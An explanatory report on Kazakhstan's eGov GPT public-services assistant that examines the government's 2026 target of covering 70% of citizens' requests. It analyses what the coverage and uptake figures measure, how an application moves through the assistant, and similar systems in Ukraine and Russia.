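# Kazakhstan's plan to expand the eGov GPT assistant to 70% of requests for government services

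## The August 2026 announcement and its background

eGov GPT is an AI assistant through which people in Kazakhstan can obtain government services by describing, in ordinary language, what they need. It identifies the service, prepares the application and returns the result. The government launched it in April 2026. Four months later, on 11 August, Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev told a government session that the assistant should cover 70% of citizens' requests by the end of the year, up from about 30%.

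### The session of 11 August

According to *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*, an account of Madiyev's report on the government's website, PrimeMinister.kz, he said that 50 of the most in-demand services were available through eGov GPT. He reported that these services made up about 30% of all citizens' applications and that citizens had used the assistant more than 150,000 times. The 30% figure and the 70% target both measure coverage, the share of all requests that are for services available through the assistant, whether or not people use it to make them.

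Madiyev had everyday requests in mind. The Times of Central Asia (2026), in *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits*, gives two examples: "I need to register my address" and "My child is starting school this year". *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan’s Digital Government Push* (Abuova, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that he wants eGov GPT to go further and become a "universal AI assistant" for all interactions between citizens and the state.

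Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who chaired the session, ordered the number of services in eGov GPT to rise to 150 by the end of the year, according to a second official account, PrimeMinister.kz's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy*. Neither official account connects this number to the share of requests that Madiyev promised, and a ministry could in principle meet one target without meeting the other.

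The assistant was one of several items on the agenda. Bektenov also told the akimats (regional and city administrations) to turn state service centers into largely self-service "AI offices" in every region by the end of the year. He asked Madiyev's ministry to list services that could move to an instant format in 2026, using the certificate that shows whether a person has a criminal record as the model. Labor Minister Askarbek Yertayev presented a separate service that matches unemployed people with vacancies, along with a plan to use AI to find people who qualify for social payments. Bektenov then put Madiyev in charge of coordinating the instructions and checking that they are carried out. Because Madiyev announced the 70% plan and also runs the ministry that has to carry it out, there is reason to seek figures from another source.

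### The ministry, the portal and the service centers

Madiyev is both a deputy prime minister and Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The government works through his ministry to bring AI into public administration, build up IT infrastructure and develop supercomputing capacity, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *President's Instructions on Digitalization*. In August 2025 the ministry was still called the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry, and Madiyev headed it then too. Two of his deputies, First Vice Minister Rostislav Konyashkin and Vice Minister Dmitry Mun, often speak about the assistant.

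The government is adding AI to eGov.kz, the e-government portal it opened on 12 April 2006. The portal began as a reference site where people could read about services and agencies, according to eGov.kz's anniversary history, *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026). Electronic services followed, then online payments, then bundles of services built around one event in a person's life. Parents, for example, can now register a birth, apply for benefits and secure a kindergarten place in one go. The portal relies on state databases and the e-government gateway, through which those databases exchange data. An assistant that prepares applications needs this infrastructure because most of the information a form asks for is already in a state database.

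The portal's phone app dates from 2012, and the state relaunched it as eGov Mobile in 2019. During the pandemic, eGov became the main channel between citizens and the state, and biometric identification, added in 2020, made online services easier to reach. By April 2026 the portal had more than 15 million registered users, and about 90% of the country's roughly 1,300 public services were available online. *Kazakhstan Rises to 16th Place in UN E-Government Development Index* (Birbayeva, 2026) reports that eGov provided more than 51 million services between January and October 2026, nearly two-thirds of them by smartphone.

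People who prefer or need to apply for documents and services in person go to a state office called a Public Service Center (TsON in Russian). Zholbarysqyzy's *Kazakhstan's Public Service Centres Go Digital* described the centers as long known for queues and paperwork. Bektenov wants them rebuilt around self-service terminals with eGov GPT.

Online services let citizens submit forms online instead of at a counter, but they still had to know which form they needed and how to fill it in. eGov GPT is an attempt to choose the form and fill it in for them.

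### Language models and agents

A large language model is an AI model trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, it can interpret a request in everyday wording and write a sensible reply, though the reply may be wrong.

An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model selects a step, such as looking up a registered address in a state database. The program performs that step in the other system, and the model selects the next one based on the result. A multi-agent platform divides the work among several agents.

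The distinction matters for Kazakhstan because the government has built both kinds of tool, under confusingly similar names.

### From a chat helper to eGov GPT

The idea of a conversational assistant predates eGov GPT by at least two years. In early 2024 Bagdat Mussin, then the minister responsible for digital development, told the Digital Almaty forum that Kazakhstan had started work on a system similar to ChatGPT. According to Ratel.kz's *Kazakhstan starts development of ChatGPT analog* (2024), citizens, non-residents and businesspeople would be able to use it to communicate with state bodies at any hour. The ministry was also working with Nazarbayev University in Astana and wanted a large language model for Kazakh.

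The first tool in wide use was eGov AI, a chat assistant that the state added next to the search bar in a new version of eGov Mobile on 14 August 2025. It answers users' questions by explaining in plain language what to do and, if needed, opens the right section of the app, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available to citizens* (2025). The announcement describes help with finding information but does not mention preparing applications. In early April 2026 Mun said that users had consulted the AI consultant in eGov Mobile more than two million times, according to El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026).

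Slides from December 2025 on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, list an "eGov AI (based on GPT)", a custom agent built into GPT and open to a wide audience. This agent is easy to confuse with eGov GPT, but it was a version of the question-answering assistant, and the letters GPT in its name are not evidence that eGov GPT descends from it.

While still in his earlier post, Madiyev announced that people would be able to obtain public services through AI agents on eGov and in ChatGPT. According to Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park, the ministry intended to work with other agencies to develop 50 agents for around seven million citizens by the end of 2026.

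In early January 2026, Madiyev told a government meeting that his ministry had developed AlemGPT and was already testing it. The multi-agent platform was meant to take a citizen or business from first request to final result in one place. Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan* described a slide from the meeting that showed chat replacing the eGov site's usual navigation. In this design, users describe their situation, and the system suggests services and helps them apply. El.kz's *AI for public services*, dated 6 January 2026, covered the same announcement.

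On 2 April, El.kz was still reporting Mun's remarks on AlemGPT in the future tense. In his example, a parent who wants to move a child to another school would say so aloud, the agent would select the options and fetch the data, and the parent would confirm with biometrics. According to Madiyev's later account, eGov GPT went live that same month. The August accounts do not give the day.

### Whether eGov GPT is AlemGPT under a new name

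Official descriptions leave this open, and the evidence points both ways.

Much of the evidence suggests that AlemGPT was simply renamed eGov GPT. Madiyev described AlemGPT in January in almost the same terms as he described eGov GPT in August. The Times of Central Asia wrote in August that the government had been testing eGov GPT earlier in the year, but the platform Madiyev had announced as being in testing was AlemGPT. On 28 May, about a month after eGov GPT's launch, Marabai (2026) reported in *This country’s AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off* that Kazakhstan had launched AlemGPT as a chatbot for public services, and did not mention eGov GPT. The article was partner content for Euronews, so it is weak as independent reporting, but it quotes a manager at National Information Technologies, the state company that operates the e-government system, who also spoke of AlemGPT.

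The main evidence that AlemGPT and eGov GPT are separate is a written answer from the ministry, published on 5 February in El.kz's *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026). It describes AlemGPT as a platform intended partly as the foundation for AI assistants within eGov, which would make eGov GPT a product built on AlemGPT. The same article also calls AlemGPT "a national language model", which is hard to reconcile with that description. The dates are reasonably consistent with the two being separate, since eGov.kz still described AlemGPT as a platform in testing on 13 April, the month eGov GPT launched.

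Later usage does not establish whether AlemGPT simply became eGov GPT in April. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Showcases Achievements in Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation at the United Nations* (2026) reported that the country's delegation presented an "eGov.GPT system" at UN headquarters in June. But GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026), posted on the ministry's news page on 23 October, described a self-service center in Astana built around an assistant called "alem.gpt". In August, Madiyev had promised eGov GPT terminals for this kind of self-service space. The ministry's use of the old name in October suggests that AlemGPT had not simply become eGov GPT six months earlier, but its press office may have been slow to adopt the new name.

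AlemGPT and eGov GPT are probably a platform and a product built on it, since this is the only reading supported by a direct statement from the ministry, but this is still a guess. Promises made about AlemGPT therefore may not hold for eGov GPT. For example, Mun's statement in April that the system runs on a closed network with a domestic supercomputer was about AlemGPT.

### The Year of Digitalization and the Digital Qazaqstan strategy

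The political calendar partly explains the timing. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence, and he wants Kazakhstan to become a fully digital state within three years. *Kazakhstan drafts strategy for full-scale AI introduction* (Interfax-Kazakhstan, 2026) reports that Bektenov announced a draft strategy for this on 28 April. Tokayev approved it on 9 June under the name Digital Qazaqstan, according to Madiyev in PrimeMinister.kz's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*. At the August session, Bektenov gave the ministry one week to finish agreeing the action plan with other agencies. *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (Birbayeva, 2026) reports that officials unveiled the plan on 26 August and that Konyashkin used the occasion to promote eGov GPT.

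The strategy runs to 2029 and extends well beyond public services. The government forecasts that applying it in industry, logistics and energy will add up to 1.5 percentage points to annual GDP growth, according to *Казахстан вошел в топ-25 электронных правительств мира* (2026) in the newspaper Время, which cites the government's website. A chat assistant for certificates and registrations would account for very little of that increase.

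In October, Madiyev told the government that AI-based services should make up 40% of all public services by 2028, and that the time needed to obtain a service should halve by 2029. Both goals appear in Astana TV's Kazakh-language report *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026). The 40% is a share of services, while the 70% planned for eGov GPT is a share of requests, and these shares can differ widely. If the assistant reaches 150 services, it will offer less than 12% of the roughly 1,300 that exist, but those 150 could still account for most requests because demand is very uneven across services.

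### The UN ranking

Officials often cite Kazakhstan's place in the E-Government Development Index, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs publishes every two years for 193 countries. The index is a score between 0 and 1. Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan ranked as the least developed in e-government among Central Asia’s nations* lists its three components: online services, using the department's own survey; telecommunication infrastructure, using ITU data; and human capital, using UNESCO data.

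Kazakhstan ranked 24th in 2024 with a score of 0.9009. In the 2026 survey, released in November, it ranked 16th with 0.9363, against a world average of 0.6675. Its rank has improved unevenly since 2003, when it was 83rd. It reached 28th in 2014 but fell to 39th in 2018, according to a United Nations table of earlier results. News reports use "very high" for both the broad band of scores above 0.75 and a much narrower top class of 21 countries. Kazakhstan was already in the broad band in 2024, along with 75 other countries, and entered the top class for the first time in 2026.

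Little of the latest rise can be credited to eGov GPT. The largest improvements the ministry reported, in Birbayeva's article on the ranking, were in mobile connectivity and internet access, where Kazakhstan rose from 41st to 13th place, and in education and skills, where it rose from around 42nd to 28th. A chat assistant would count, if at all, toward online services, where Kazakhstan already ranked 10th in 2024, two years before the assistant existed. A national score also does not measure how well one tool works. *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian Before Taking It Abroad*, an opinion piece by Ahn (30 November 2026), argues that a high rank is no evidence that somebody who types a request in Kazakh at a terminal in Shymkent will get the right service at the first attempt.

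## What the 30% and 70% figures measure

The 30% and 70% figures appear to be shares of requests, not of available services. PrimeMinister.kz gives Madiyev's 30% as a share "of the total volume of citizens' applications". It cannot be a share of the services themselves, because eGov GPT offered only 50 in August. Mussin told the government in June 2022 that the list of digital public services had passed roughly 1,300, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website (2022), and 50 services are less than 4% of such a list. The 70% target cannot be a share of the list either, because that would be about 910 services and Bektenov ordered 150.

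The length of the list depends on who counts the services and how. The Government of Kazakhstan's *E-Government and public services*, an undated and apparently older page, gives the number of services in the state register as 740. On that count, 150 services would be 20%, still far from 70%. The ministry also reported, in the Government of Kazakhstan's *2025 results* (2025), that citizens gained access to more than 220 digital services that year. A total of 220 would roughly fit the target, since 150 is 68% of it, but not the August figure, since 50 is only 23%. This reading also does not account for the wording about applications.

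### The formula

Coverage is a fraction, with both counts taken over the same period:

coverage = requests for the services available in the assistant ÷ requests for all services × 100%

Suppose a small country offers ten services and receives 1,000 requests a year. Of these, 400 are for address registration, 200 for criminal record certificates and 100 for vehicle registration. The other seven services share the remaining 300. An assistant that handles only address registration offers 10% of the services but covers 40% of requests. If the government adds the certificates and vehicle registration, the assistant offers 30% of the services and covers 700 of the 1,000 requests, or 70%. The other seven services would add an average of about four percentage points each, although each may take as much work to connect as one of the first three.

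In Kazakhstan, the first 50 services cover 30% of requests, an average of 0.6 percentage points each. The August accounts do not link the 150 services Bektenov ordered to the 70% figure, but if those services would bring coverage to 70%, the next 100 would add 40 points, or 0.4 each. The remaining 1,150 or so would add the last 30 points, less than 0.03 each.

Some decline is natural if the ministry started with the popular services, but the decline between the first two groups is oddly small. If the first 50 were the 50 most requested, each would have to account for at least 0.4 points, the average for the next 100. The services ranked 11th to 50th would then account for at least 16 of the 30 points, leaving no more than 14 for the top ten. It would be surprising if the ten most popular services received only one request in seven. More likely, some of the services still to come are more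 popular than some already in the assistant, or the two percentages are based on different counts.

### Which requests are in the total

Neither the August nor the October statements specify what counts as a request, and the possible totals differ greatly.

The widest possible base for the 30% and 70% figures is every public service the state provides. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Итоги работы за 2025 год* ("Results of work for 2025") counts more than 292.5 million services in 2025, 94% of them electronic. PrimeMinister.kz's *88% of Public Services Converted to Electronic Format* reports more than 215 million public services in the healthcare system that year. If the two counts use the same definition, healthcare accounts for about 74% of all public services.

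An assistant without health services could therefore cover at most about 26% of this total, less than the 30% reported in August. To reach 70%, it would have to cover a large share of the medical services.

*Государственные услуги, цифровая подготовка населения в Акмолинской области* (Каласова, 2025), a note to the ministry's public services committee, describes the services that local authorities provide in Akmola Region. The most requested were doctor's appointments, ambulance calls and the supply of medicines to certain groups of patients. Of 7.6 million services in 2024, about 96% went through separate information systems and only 2.7% through the e-government portal. The note covers one region, leaves out services from central ministries and miscalculates a fall from 7.8 to 7.6 million as 20%. Still, much of the official total may consist of services, such as ambulance calls, that few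 people would think of as applications on eGov or request through a government chat assistant.

A narrower total would be the 51.5 million services that the ministry counted people obtaining through the eGov.kz portal and the eGov Mobile app in 2025. The table uses the 2025 figures to show how many requests a year each percentage would represent.

| Possible total | Size in 2025 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
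|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public services | 292.5 million | 88 million | 205 million | 234 million |
| All except healthcare | 77.5 million | 23 million | 54 million | 62 million |
| eGov.kz and eGov Mobile | 51.5 million | 15 million | 36 million | 41 million |

The phrase "total volume of citizens' applications" fits the first row best. The plan fits the other two rows better, because under those measures the ministry could reach 70% mainly with certificates and registrations. The official accounts don't make clear which measure is meant.

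Coverage can also change when the assistant does not. The state provided 341 million services in 2024, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *Innovations in public services*, so the 2025 total was about 14% lower. A fixed group of services with 102 million requests a year would have made up 30% of the total in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

Automation could lower coverage. The government wants to provide more services proactively, without people having to apply. If address registration in the invented country became automatic, its 400 requests would disappear from both parts of the fraction, and coverage would fall from 70% to 300 ÷ 600, or 50%, even though citizens would be better off. Whether this would happen in Kazakhstan depends on whether officials count proactive services as requests.

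### The restatement of 6 October

In remarks to the government on 6 October, quoted by Astana TV, Madiyev said that 51 services were available and that by the end of the year the assistant would include the 150 most requested services, which make up 80% of total traffic. He did not mention the 70% target in the quoted remarks.

The target may have risen from 70% to 80%. Madiyev gave the 70% figure and Bektenov ordered the 150 services at the same session in August, and the ministry could have worked out afterwards that 150 services would cover 80% of requests. If the 51 services still covered about 30%, the 99 to be added would have to contribute about 50 percentage points, or an average of 0.5 each. That pattern of demand would be even stranger than the one the August figures imply. If the services already in the assistant were the most popular, the top ten could account for no more than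 about 9% of requests.

But the measure may have changed instead. The August percentages referred to applications, while the 80% in October referred to "traffic", which can also mean visits to a website or an office. Someone who opens the page for a certificate three times before applying makes three visits but only one application. A popular information page could also raise a service's share of traffic without raising its share of applications.

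The change of word is weak evidence by itself, since officials may use "traffic" loosely and the August wording comes from English-language accounts. A bigger problem is that Madiyev did not say what share of traffic the 51 existing services made up. Without that figure, nobody can tell how far the assistant was from 80% in October, and it is too early to call 80% a more ambitious target than 70%. The 70% target is the better one to check at the end of the year because it comes with a figure for August.

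### The top ten services

A statement by First Vice Minister Konyashkin on 26 August casts further doubt on whether officials are using a single measure. Birbayeva quotes him as saying that the ministry had been working on the top ten government services, "which account for 79–80% of all traffic from our citizens".

If he was counting the same requests as Madiyev, the 50 most requested services would include those ten and cover at least 79%, not 30%. His figure is also hard to reconcile with the October one. If ten services make up 79–80% of traffic and the top 150 make up 80%, the 140 services in between add one point at most. The remaining 1,150 or so services would share the other 20 points and average more requests each than the 140 ranked above them. Even if rounding accounted for a point or two, demand would have to be almost identical across more than a thousand very different services.

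One explanation is that Konyashkin was talking about visits to Public Service Centers. In Birbayeva's article, his remark directly follows the news that such visits fell by 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. This 30% is unrelated to the coverage figure. PrimeMinister.kz attributed the fall in applications at the centers to popular services moving online, and named vehicle registration, cadastral passports, residence registration and electronic digital signatures. If moving a few services online can remove nearly a third of the centers' work, demand there is probably concentrated in a small number of services.

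The most popular services also differ by channel. On the eGov.kz portal in 2025, they included certificates of pension contributions, registration at a clinic and certificates about property ownership. In Akmola, medical services were the most popular, and the state corporation that runs the service centers handled only 0.4% of the services local authorities provided. So ten services could easily account for most requests at the service centers but only a small share of all requests.

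Another explanation is that the assistant still lacks several of the most popular services. PrimeMinister.kz described the August selection as "50 of the most in-demand services", which may not be the top 50. The small drop from 0.6 to 0.4 points per service suggests such gaps. Healthcare's large share of the national total also suggests them, if the assistant offers few medical services.

This could reconcile 30% with 79–80% even if both figures use the same measure, but the assistant's coverage would be peculiar. All services outside the top ten would make up 20–21% of requests, so at least nine of the assistant's 30 percentage points would have to come from the top ten. The assistant would still not cover most of the demand for those ten. The ministry could then get most of the way to 70% by adding a handful of services, so ordering 100 more would be a roundabout way to reach that target.

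The office-visit explanation has better support, but all of it is circumstantial because Konyashkin did not mention offices in the quoted sentence. No official account names popular services that the assistant lacks. Both explanations may be partly true, and Konyashkin may also have misspoken or been misquoted. His 79–80% figure does not show that eGov GPT already covers most requests, because he said that the ministry was working on the ten services, not that all of them were in the assistant.

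### Uptake and the goal for 2028

Even a well-defined coverage figure only describes what people could request through the assistant. Uptake, the share of requests that they actually make through it, has the same denominator but a different numerator:

uptake = requests made through the assistant ÷ requests for all services × 100%

In the invented country, 70% coverage means that people could make 700 of their 1,000 requests through the assistant. If they make 35 that way and use websites or offices for the rest, uptake is 3.5%. Uptake cannot exceed coverage, but the ministry can raise coverage by connecting more services even if the assistant gains no users. The 150,000 uses reported in August would amount to less than 1% of four months of eGov requests at the 2025 rate, even if every use had been a completed request.

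Madiyev's October goal of a 40% share for AI-based services by 2028 is also different. If he meant a share of the list, the state would need about 520 AI-based services out of 1,300, more than three times the number planned for eGov GPT by the end of 2026. He could also have meant a share of the services people receive, in which case a few heavily used ones might be enough.

The term "AI-based" is just as open to interpretation. In the same remarks, Madiyev said that AI in e-Otinish, the state's system for citizens' appeals, had processed more than 3.2 million appeals. The government could approach 40% without adding anything to eGov GPT if a service qualifies because an agency uses AI to process the paperwork, but the goal is much harder to reach if a service qualifies only when citizens can obtain it from an AI assistant.

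The government's published summaries do not resolve this. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029* promises that the state will provide key services only proactively, but does not define an AI-based service. PrimeMinister.kz's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029* includes his goal of halving service times but not the 40% goal.

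## How a request becomes a completed service

Officials have described only some of the steps between a request to eGov GPT and the result. Ahn imagines a woman who has lost her identity card and asks for a new one in a mixture of Kazakh and Russian. Officials have not confirmed that the assistant can handle this request, but the ordinary online procedure for replacing a card is public and shows what an assistant would have to do.

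| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the service | The person's description | One service from the assistant's list | Official accounts of eGov GPT |
| Ask for missing details | The rules of the service and what the person has said so far | Answers to a few questions | Usual in such systems |
| Fill in the form | The answers and state records | A draft application | Official accounts mention the draft but not the source of the data |
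| Sign and pay | The draft, proof of identity and any fee | A signed application | Plans for AlemGPT and the ordinary eGov procedure |
| Submit | The signed application | A case at the responsible agency | Implied by official accounts |
| Return the result | The agency's decision | A document or a refusal | Official accounts mention a result but not refusals |

Government descriptions differ on how much the assistant does alone. PrimeMinister.kz calls it capable of "independently selecting and processing" services. The Times of Central Asia cites another government description, in which the assistant identifies the right service and helps the person complete it online. The second description is more plausible for any service that needs a signature, because the person has to sign before the application can proceed.

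### Choosing the service

Madiyev said in August that a short description of the situation is enough (Tastanova, 2026, *Незримый ассистент*). People can type or speak the description.

Developers of such systems usually give the language model a list of services with a short description of each. The model returns the code of the service that best fits the request, and ordinary software then loads the rules for that service. If two services fit about equally well, a careful design has the assistant ask a clarifying question. The official accounts do not show whether eGov GPT works this way.

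Madiyev's two examples differ a good deal in difficulty. "I need to register my address" refers to one procedure, perhaps with a choice between permanent and temporary registration. "My child is starting school this year" is harder because it only describes a situation. The parent probably wants to enroll the child, but might also be asking about a benefit or a medical certificate.

The eGov Mobile app had a simpler tool for such situations before eGov GPT existed. The version that eGov.kz announced in August 2025 has a catalog of real-life situations, each with a short survey. The user's answers produce a personal set of instructions, and a user who finds the instructions unhelpful can retake the survey to get an alternative. A fixed survey covers only the situations its designers thought of, but the same answers always produce the same instructions. A language model accepts almost any wording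 but is less predictable.

The assistant can match a request to the wrong service. If the woman writes only that she has lost her card, the assistant might start an application for a driver's license, or she might mean a bank card. Less obviously, people may ask for services the assistant does not offer. At 30% coverage, this would happen with seven requests in ten if people asked it for services in the same proportions as they apply for them elsewhere. The assistant should then say that it does not offer the service and point to the right page or office. If it always picked the nearest match, it would lead many people into applications they never wanted.

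### Filling in the form

Once the assistant has identified the right service, it needs any information the state does not already have. For a lost card, that might be the reason for the replacement and how the applicant wants to collect the new one. El.kz reported in January that AlemGPT would help users fill in the required data and check that their actions were correct, which was supposed to reduce errors and repeat requests.

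Users should not have to answer questions for most of the form, and this depends little on AI. According to its App Store description, eGov Mobile fills in personal data from the user's account, so users do not have to enter it again. A language model adds the ability to take details from a conversation and put them in the right fields. In a typical design, it passes these details to ordinary software as a structured list, and the software rejects impossible values, such as an identification number with a missing digit, before anything reaches a state database.

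This kind of software cannot detect when a well-formed record is out of date. If the register still has the woman's surname from before her marriage, the draft will have it too. According to an older eGov.kz FAQ, user data come from the state database of individuals, and an old photograph in that database can be changed only when the person gets a new identity card. Photographs on driver's licenses come from a separate Interior Ministry database. The assistant cannot correct any of these records by rewriting a form. Someone who trusts it may also check the draft less carefully than a form she filled in herself.

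Consent can be missing as well. The assistant may need the woman's permission to look up a record, and eGov Mobile keeps a history of the consents each user has given. Some applications also depend on another person. If a tenant wants to register at an apartment and the rules require the owner's agreement, the assistant can prepare everything in a minute but must still wait for the owner to respond.

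### Signing and paying

The August accounts of eGov GPT do not mention signatures. The closest official description is Mun's school-transfer example in El.kz, in which the parent confirms with biometrics, but Mun was describing AlemGPT.

It is unclear whether the biometric check would itself count as the signature. The two are separate steps in the ordinary procedure for replacing an identity card. eGov.kz's *Replace national ID via eGov.kz and eGov Mobile app* (2025) lists the steps on the portal: log in, choose the service, pass biometric identification, fill in the information, sign the application and pay the state fee. In eGov Mobile, however, a face scan can also unlock the signature. According to gov.kz's *eGov mobile app*, users link their electronic digital signature once to a four-digit PIN and to the phone's face or fingerprint recognition, and then no longer have to select the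 signature and type its password. Mun may have meant this use of a face scan to unlock the signature.

Signing is also the last good chance for users to catch an earlier mistake. To do so, they need to see what they are signing, such as the name of the service, the filled-in data and the fee, rather than just a request to look into the camera. No official account describes what eGov GPT users see at this point.

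Someone who has lost both her card and her phone has a harder time, because eGov Mobile accepts a digital signature or a one-time password at login and she may have neither. The website of the state corporation that runs the Public Service Centers, gov4c.kz, offers home visits by a "personal manager" to people who cannot get to a center. They can order a visit online or by calling 1414, but she would have to borrow a phone to do so.

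### Submitting the application and returning the result

After the applicant signs, the application goes from the assistant to the responsible agency. A good assistant can make sure the application arrives complete, but it cannot speed up the agency's decision.

Madiyev gave an example of this in August, though it did not involve eGov GPT. PrimeMinister.kz reported that about 3,000 applications for connection to utility networks and for technical conditions had been stuck with the utility companies for more than three months, when the standard is five working days. A chat assistant would have made the applications tidier without shortening the queue.

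A certificate can arrive as an electronic file, but an identity card has to be printed and collected. The Public Service Centers have lockers in an area that is open around the clock, but applicants must choose this option when they apply, according to gov4c.kz. If the assistant doesn't ask about delivery, the applicant could still have to go to the counter, even if every other step was done correctly.

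Madiyev promised that the assistant would see the matter through to a result, but he did not say what it does if that result is a refusal by the agency. The applicant would need at least the reason and a way to object.

There is also no published description of how the assistant transfers someone to a human adviser. Ahn says testers should record whether the assistant refers a visitor to a consultant when it should. In a digital office the consultant is a few meters away, but a person at home may get no help beyond the telephone line unless the chat has a button or a rule for transferring them. An adviser who cannot see the conversation will have to start again from the first question.

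Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If each of six steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, about 74% of requests (0.95⁶) reach the right result. For 95% to get there, each step would have to work more than 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real chain could do better because a person who spots a mistake can often fix it. But because failures can accumulate across steps, the accuracy figures for the older eGov AI, which came from checking answers to questions, cannot be applied directly to an assistant that files applications.

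According to Birbayeva's August article, more than 20,000 services had been delivered in the chat format by an unspecified earlier date. This is the only published indication of how many conversations end in a completed service. Madiyev's figure for that month was 150,000 uses. The figures may differ because of their dates, or because many uses ended without an application.

### What the ministry means by "multi-agent"

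A multi-agent system usually has several programs, each with its own instructions and access to tools, and often another that coordinates them. For the lost card, one agent might recognize the request, another fetch the records and a third compare the draft with the rules. Developers like this arrangement because they can give each agent narrow permissions. For example, an agent that only reads the woman's question doesn't need access to the population register. But details can get lost when one agent passes work to another, and it is harder to tell which agent made a mistake.

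The ministry's explanation is vaguer. In a written reply to El.kz in February, it described AlemGPT as a system that accompanies a citizen through every stage of a service, analyzes requests, works with government information systems and automatically processes data and applications. A single agent with the right tools could do all of that, and the ministry did not explain why the platform needs more than one.

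Other statements suggest that the ministry intended a broader system, with separate agents for separate fields behind one common entrance. In April, Mun described an "ecosystem" of more than 50 agents, with AlemGPT at its head. Astana Hub reported that the ministry had chosen tasks for its agents by identifying the most time-consuming dealings between the state and citizens. A map of 50 agents in the December 2025 slides on the ITU's website includes consultants on taxes, transport and consular questions, but also tools for officials, such as an assistant for police emergency operators and a budget forecaster. The 50 agents are therefore not the same as the 50 services in eGov GPT.

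According to Ahn, the government has ordered central agencies not to develop separate AI agents for the public unless those agents connect to eGov GPT. This fits the idea of a common entrance. In this design, the assistant might pass the lost-card request to an agent that specializes in identity documents. No official account makes clear whether eGov GPT already does this or still handles all its services itself.

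The ministry's announcements also omit how many agents eGov GPT uses, which databases each can read or change, what happens when two agents produce conflicting results, when the system must stop for the user's approval, and how much of a conversation it keeps. GOV.KZ reports that National Information Technologies, the organization behind eGov GPT, received a prize for it in October as government technology project of the year. The same company operates the e-government system, which makes it easier to believe that the assistant is properly connected to state systems but doesn't show how well the connection works.

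### Answering, filing and acting without an application

The older eGov AI would explain how to replace the lost card and leave the woman to file the application. A wrong answer would waste her time, but she would have a fair chance of noticing, because the form's title and questions would not match her problem. When an assistant files the application, the same misunderstanding can put a wrong request into a state system under her signature. The assistant may also prevent mistakes that people make on their own, such as using an outdated form or leaving a field empty. Nobody has published a comparison of how often the assistant and people filing on their own make mistakes.

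In a proactive service, the state searches its own records for people who seem to qualify and starts the process without waiting for a request. Since August, AI has helped assign one-time payments for holidays and commemorative dates in this way, according to primeminister.kz's *AI Increases Objectivity and Speed in Provision of Social Services* (2026). The system finds likely recipients and drafts the award, and a local government body makes the final decision.

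Proactive services, which the state offers without a request, avoid the risk of misreading a request but depend even more on accurate records. If a database wrongly lists someone as ineligible, that person receives no refusal and may never learn that they qualified. Proactive services also suit only events that the state can see. A register can show that an identity card is about to expire, so the state could offer a renewal, but it cannot show that someone has lost their card.

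Several services that officials present alongside the proactive ones still require citizens to act. The new social support platform, which has run in all 20 regions since June, delivers 13 local support measures. People submit one application, and the system collects the supporting information. The Labor Ministry's employment service sends people offers, but they still have to take the job. In a July trial in Pavlodar Region, it sent 39,000 messages, and 962 recipients later found work. The Times of Central Asia notes that these figures do not show how many found work because of the service.

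### Which services are available

Officials have said several times how many services eGov GPT includes, but none of these announcements includes a list. At the end of November, Ahn still put the number at about 50. The services named below come from examples and related plans.

| Service | What has been published | In eGov GPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Address registration | Madiyev's example of a request to eGov GPT | Very likely |
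| Starting school | Madiyev's other example | Very likely, but he did not name the exact service |
| Moving a child to another school | Mun's example for AlemGPT in April | Unknown |
| Identity cards, passports and driver's licenses | Planned for terminals in the rebuilt service centers | Unknown |
| Vehicle registration, cadastral passports and digital signatures | Named among popular services that moved online | Unknown |

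The terminals have eGov GPT installed, but visitors may not use it to apply for identity documents there. The Times of Central Asia mentions requests through the assistant and applications for identity documents as two separate things that visitors will be able to do, and a terminal can offer an ordinary on-screen form next to the chat.

The request in the school example probably leads to the first-grade enrollment service. The ministry rebuilt that service with the Ministry of Education and the telecom company Kazakhtelecom, and the service had processed more than 365,000 applications by August. Madiyev did not say how many of them, if any, came through the assistant.

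### Similar assistants in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has a similar assistant, Diia.AI, on its public services portal Diia. When the Ukrainian government opened it for public testing in September 2025, it could answer questions and issue one document by itself, an income certificate. That was a sensible first service because the state already holds the data and the certificate is electronic, so nothing has to be printed or collected. Kazakhstan's assistant appeared seven months later and had 50 services by August 2026, but without a list of them, nobody can tell how many are as simple as issuing a certificate.

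Russia's plan resembles Kazakhstan's more closely. The Russian digital ministry plans to provide the 50 most popular services through dialogue on the state portal Gosuslugi in 2026, Deputy Minister Sergei Tsvetkov said in September, according to Samusenko (2026), in *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты*. The ministry also wants to put its existing chatbot, Robot Max, on 1,200 websites of federal and regional bodies and use it to pass people's inquiries to those bodies. Kazakhstan is asking agencies to connect their agents to one assistant, while Russia would place the same assistant on the agencies' own sites. The Russian plan at least includes a route from the chatbot to the agency, though not necessarily to a person who answers at once. In late September it was still a plan, while Kazakhstan had already reported 50 working services. Russia's minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in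 November that Gosuslugi could become a universal national AI agent, partly because the state already knows so much about its users, as Mamonova (2026) reported in *Шадаев: портал "Госуслуги" может стать национальным ИИ-агентом*.

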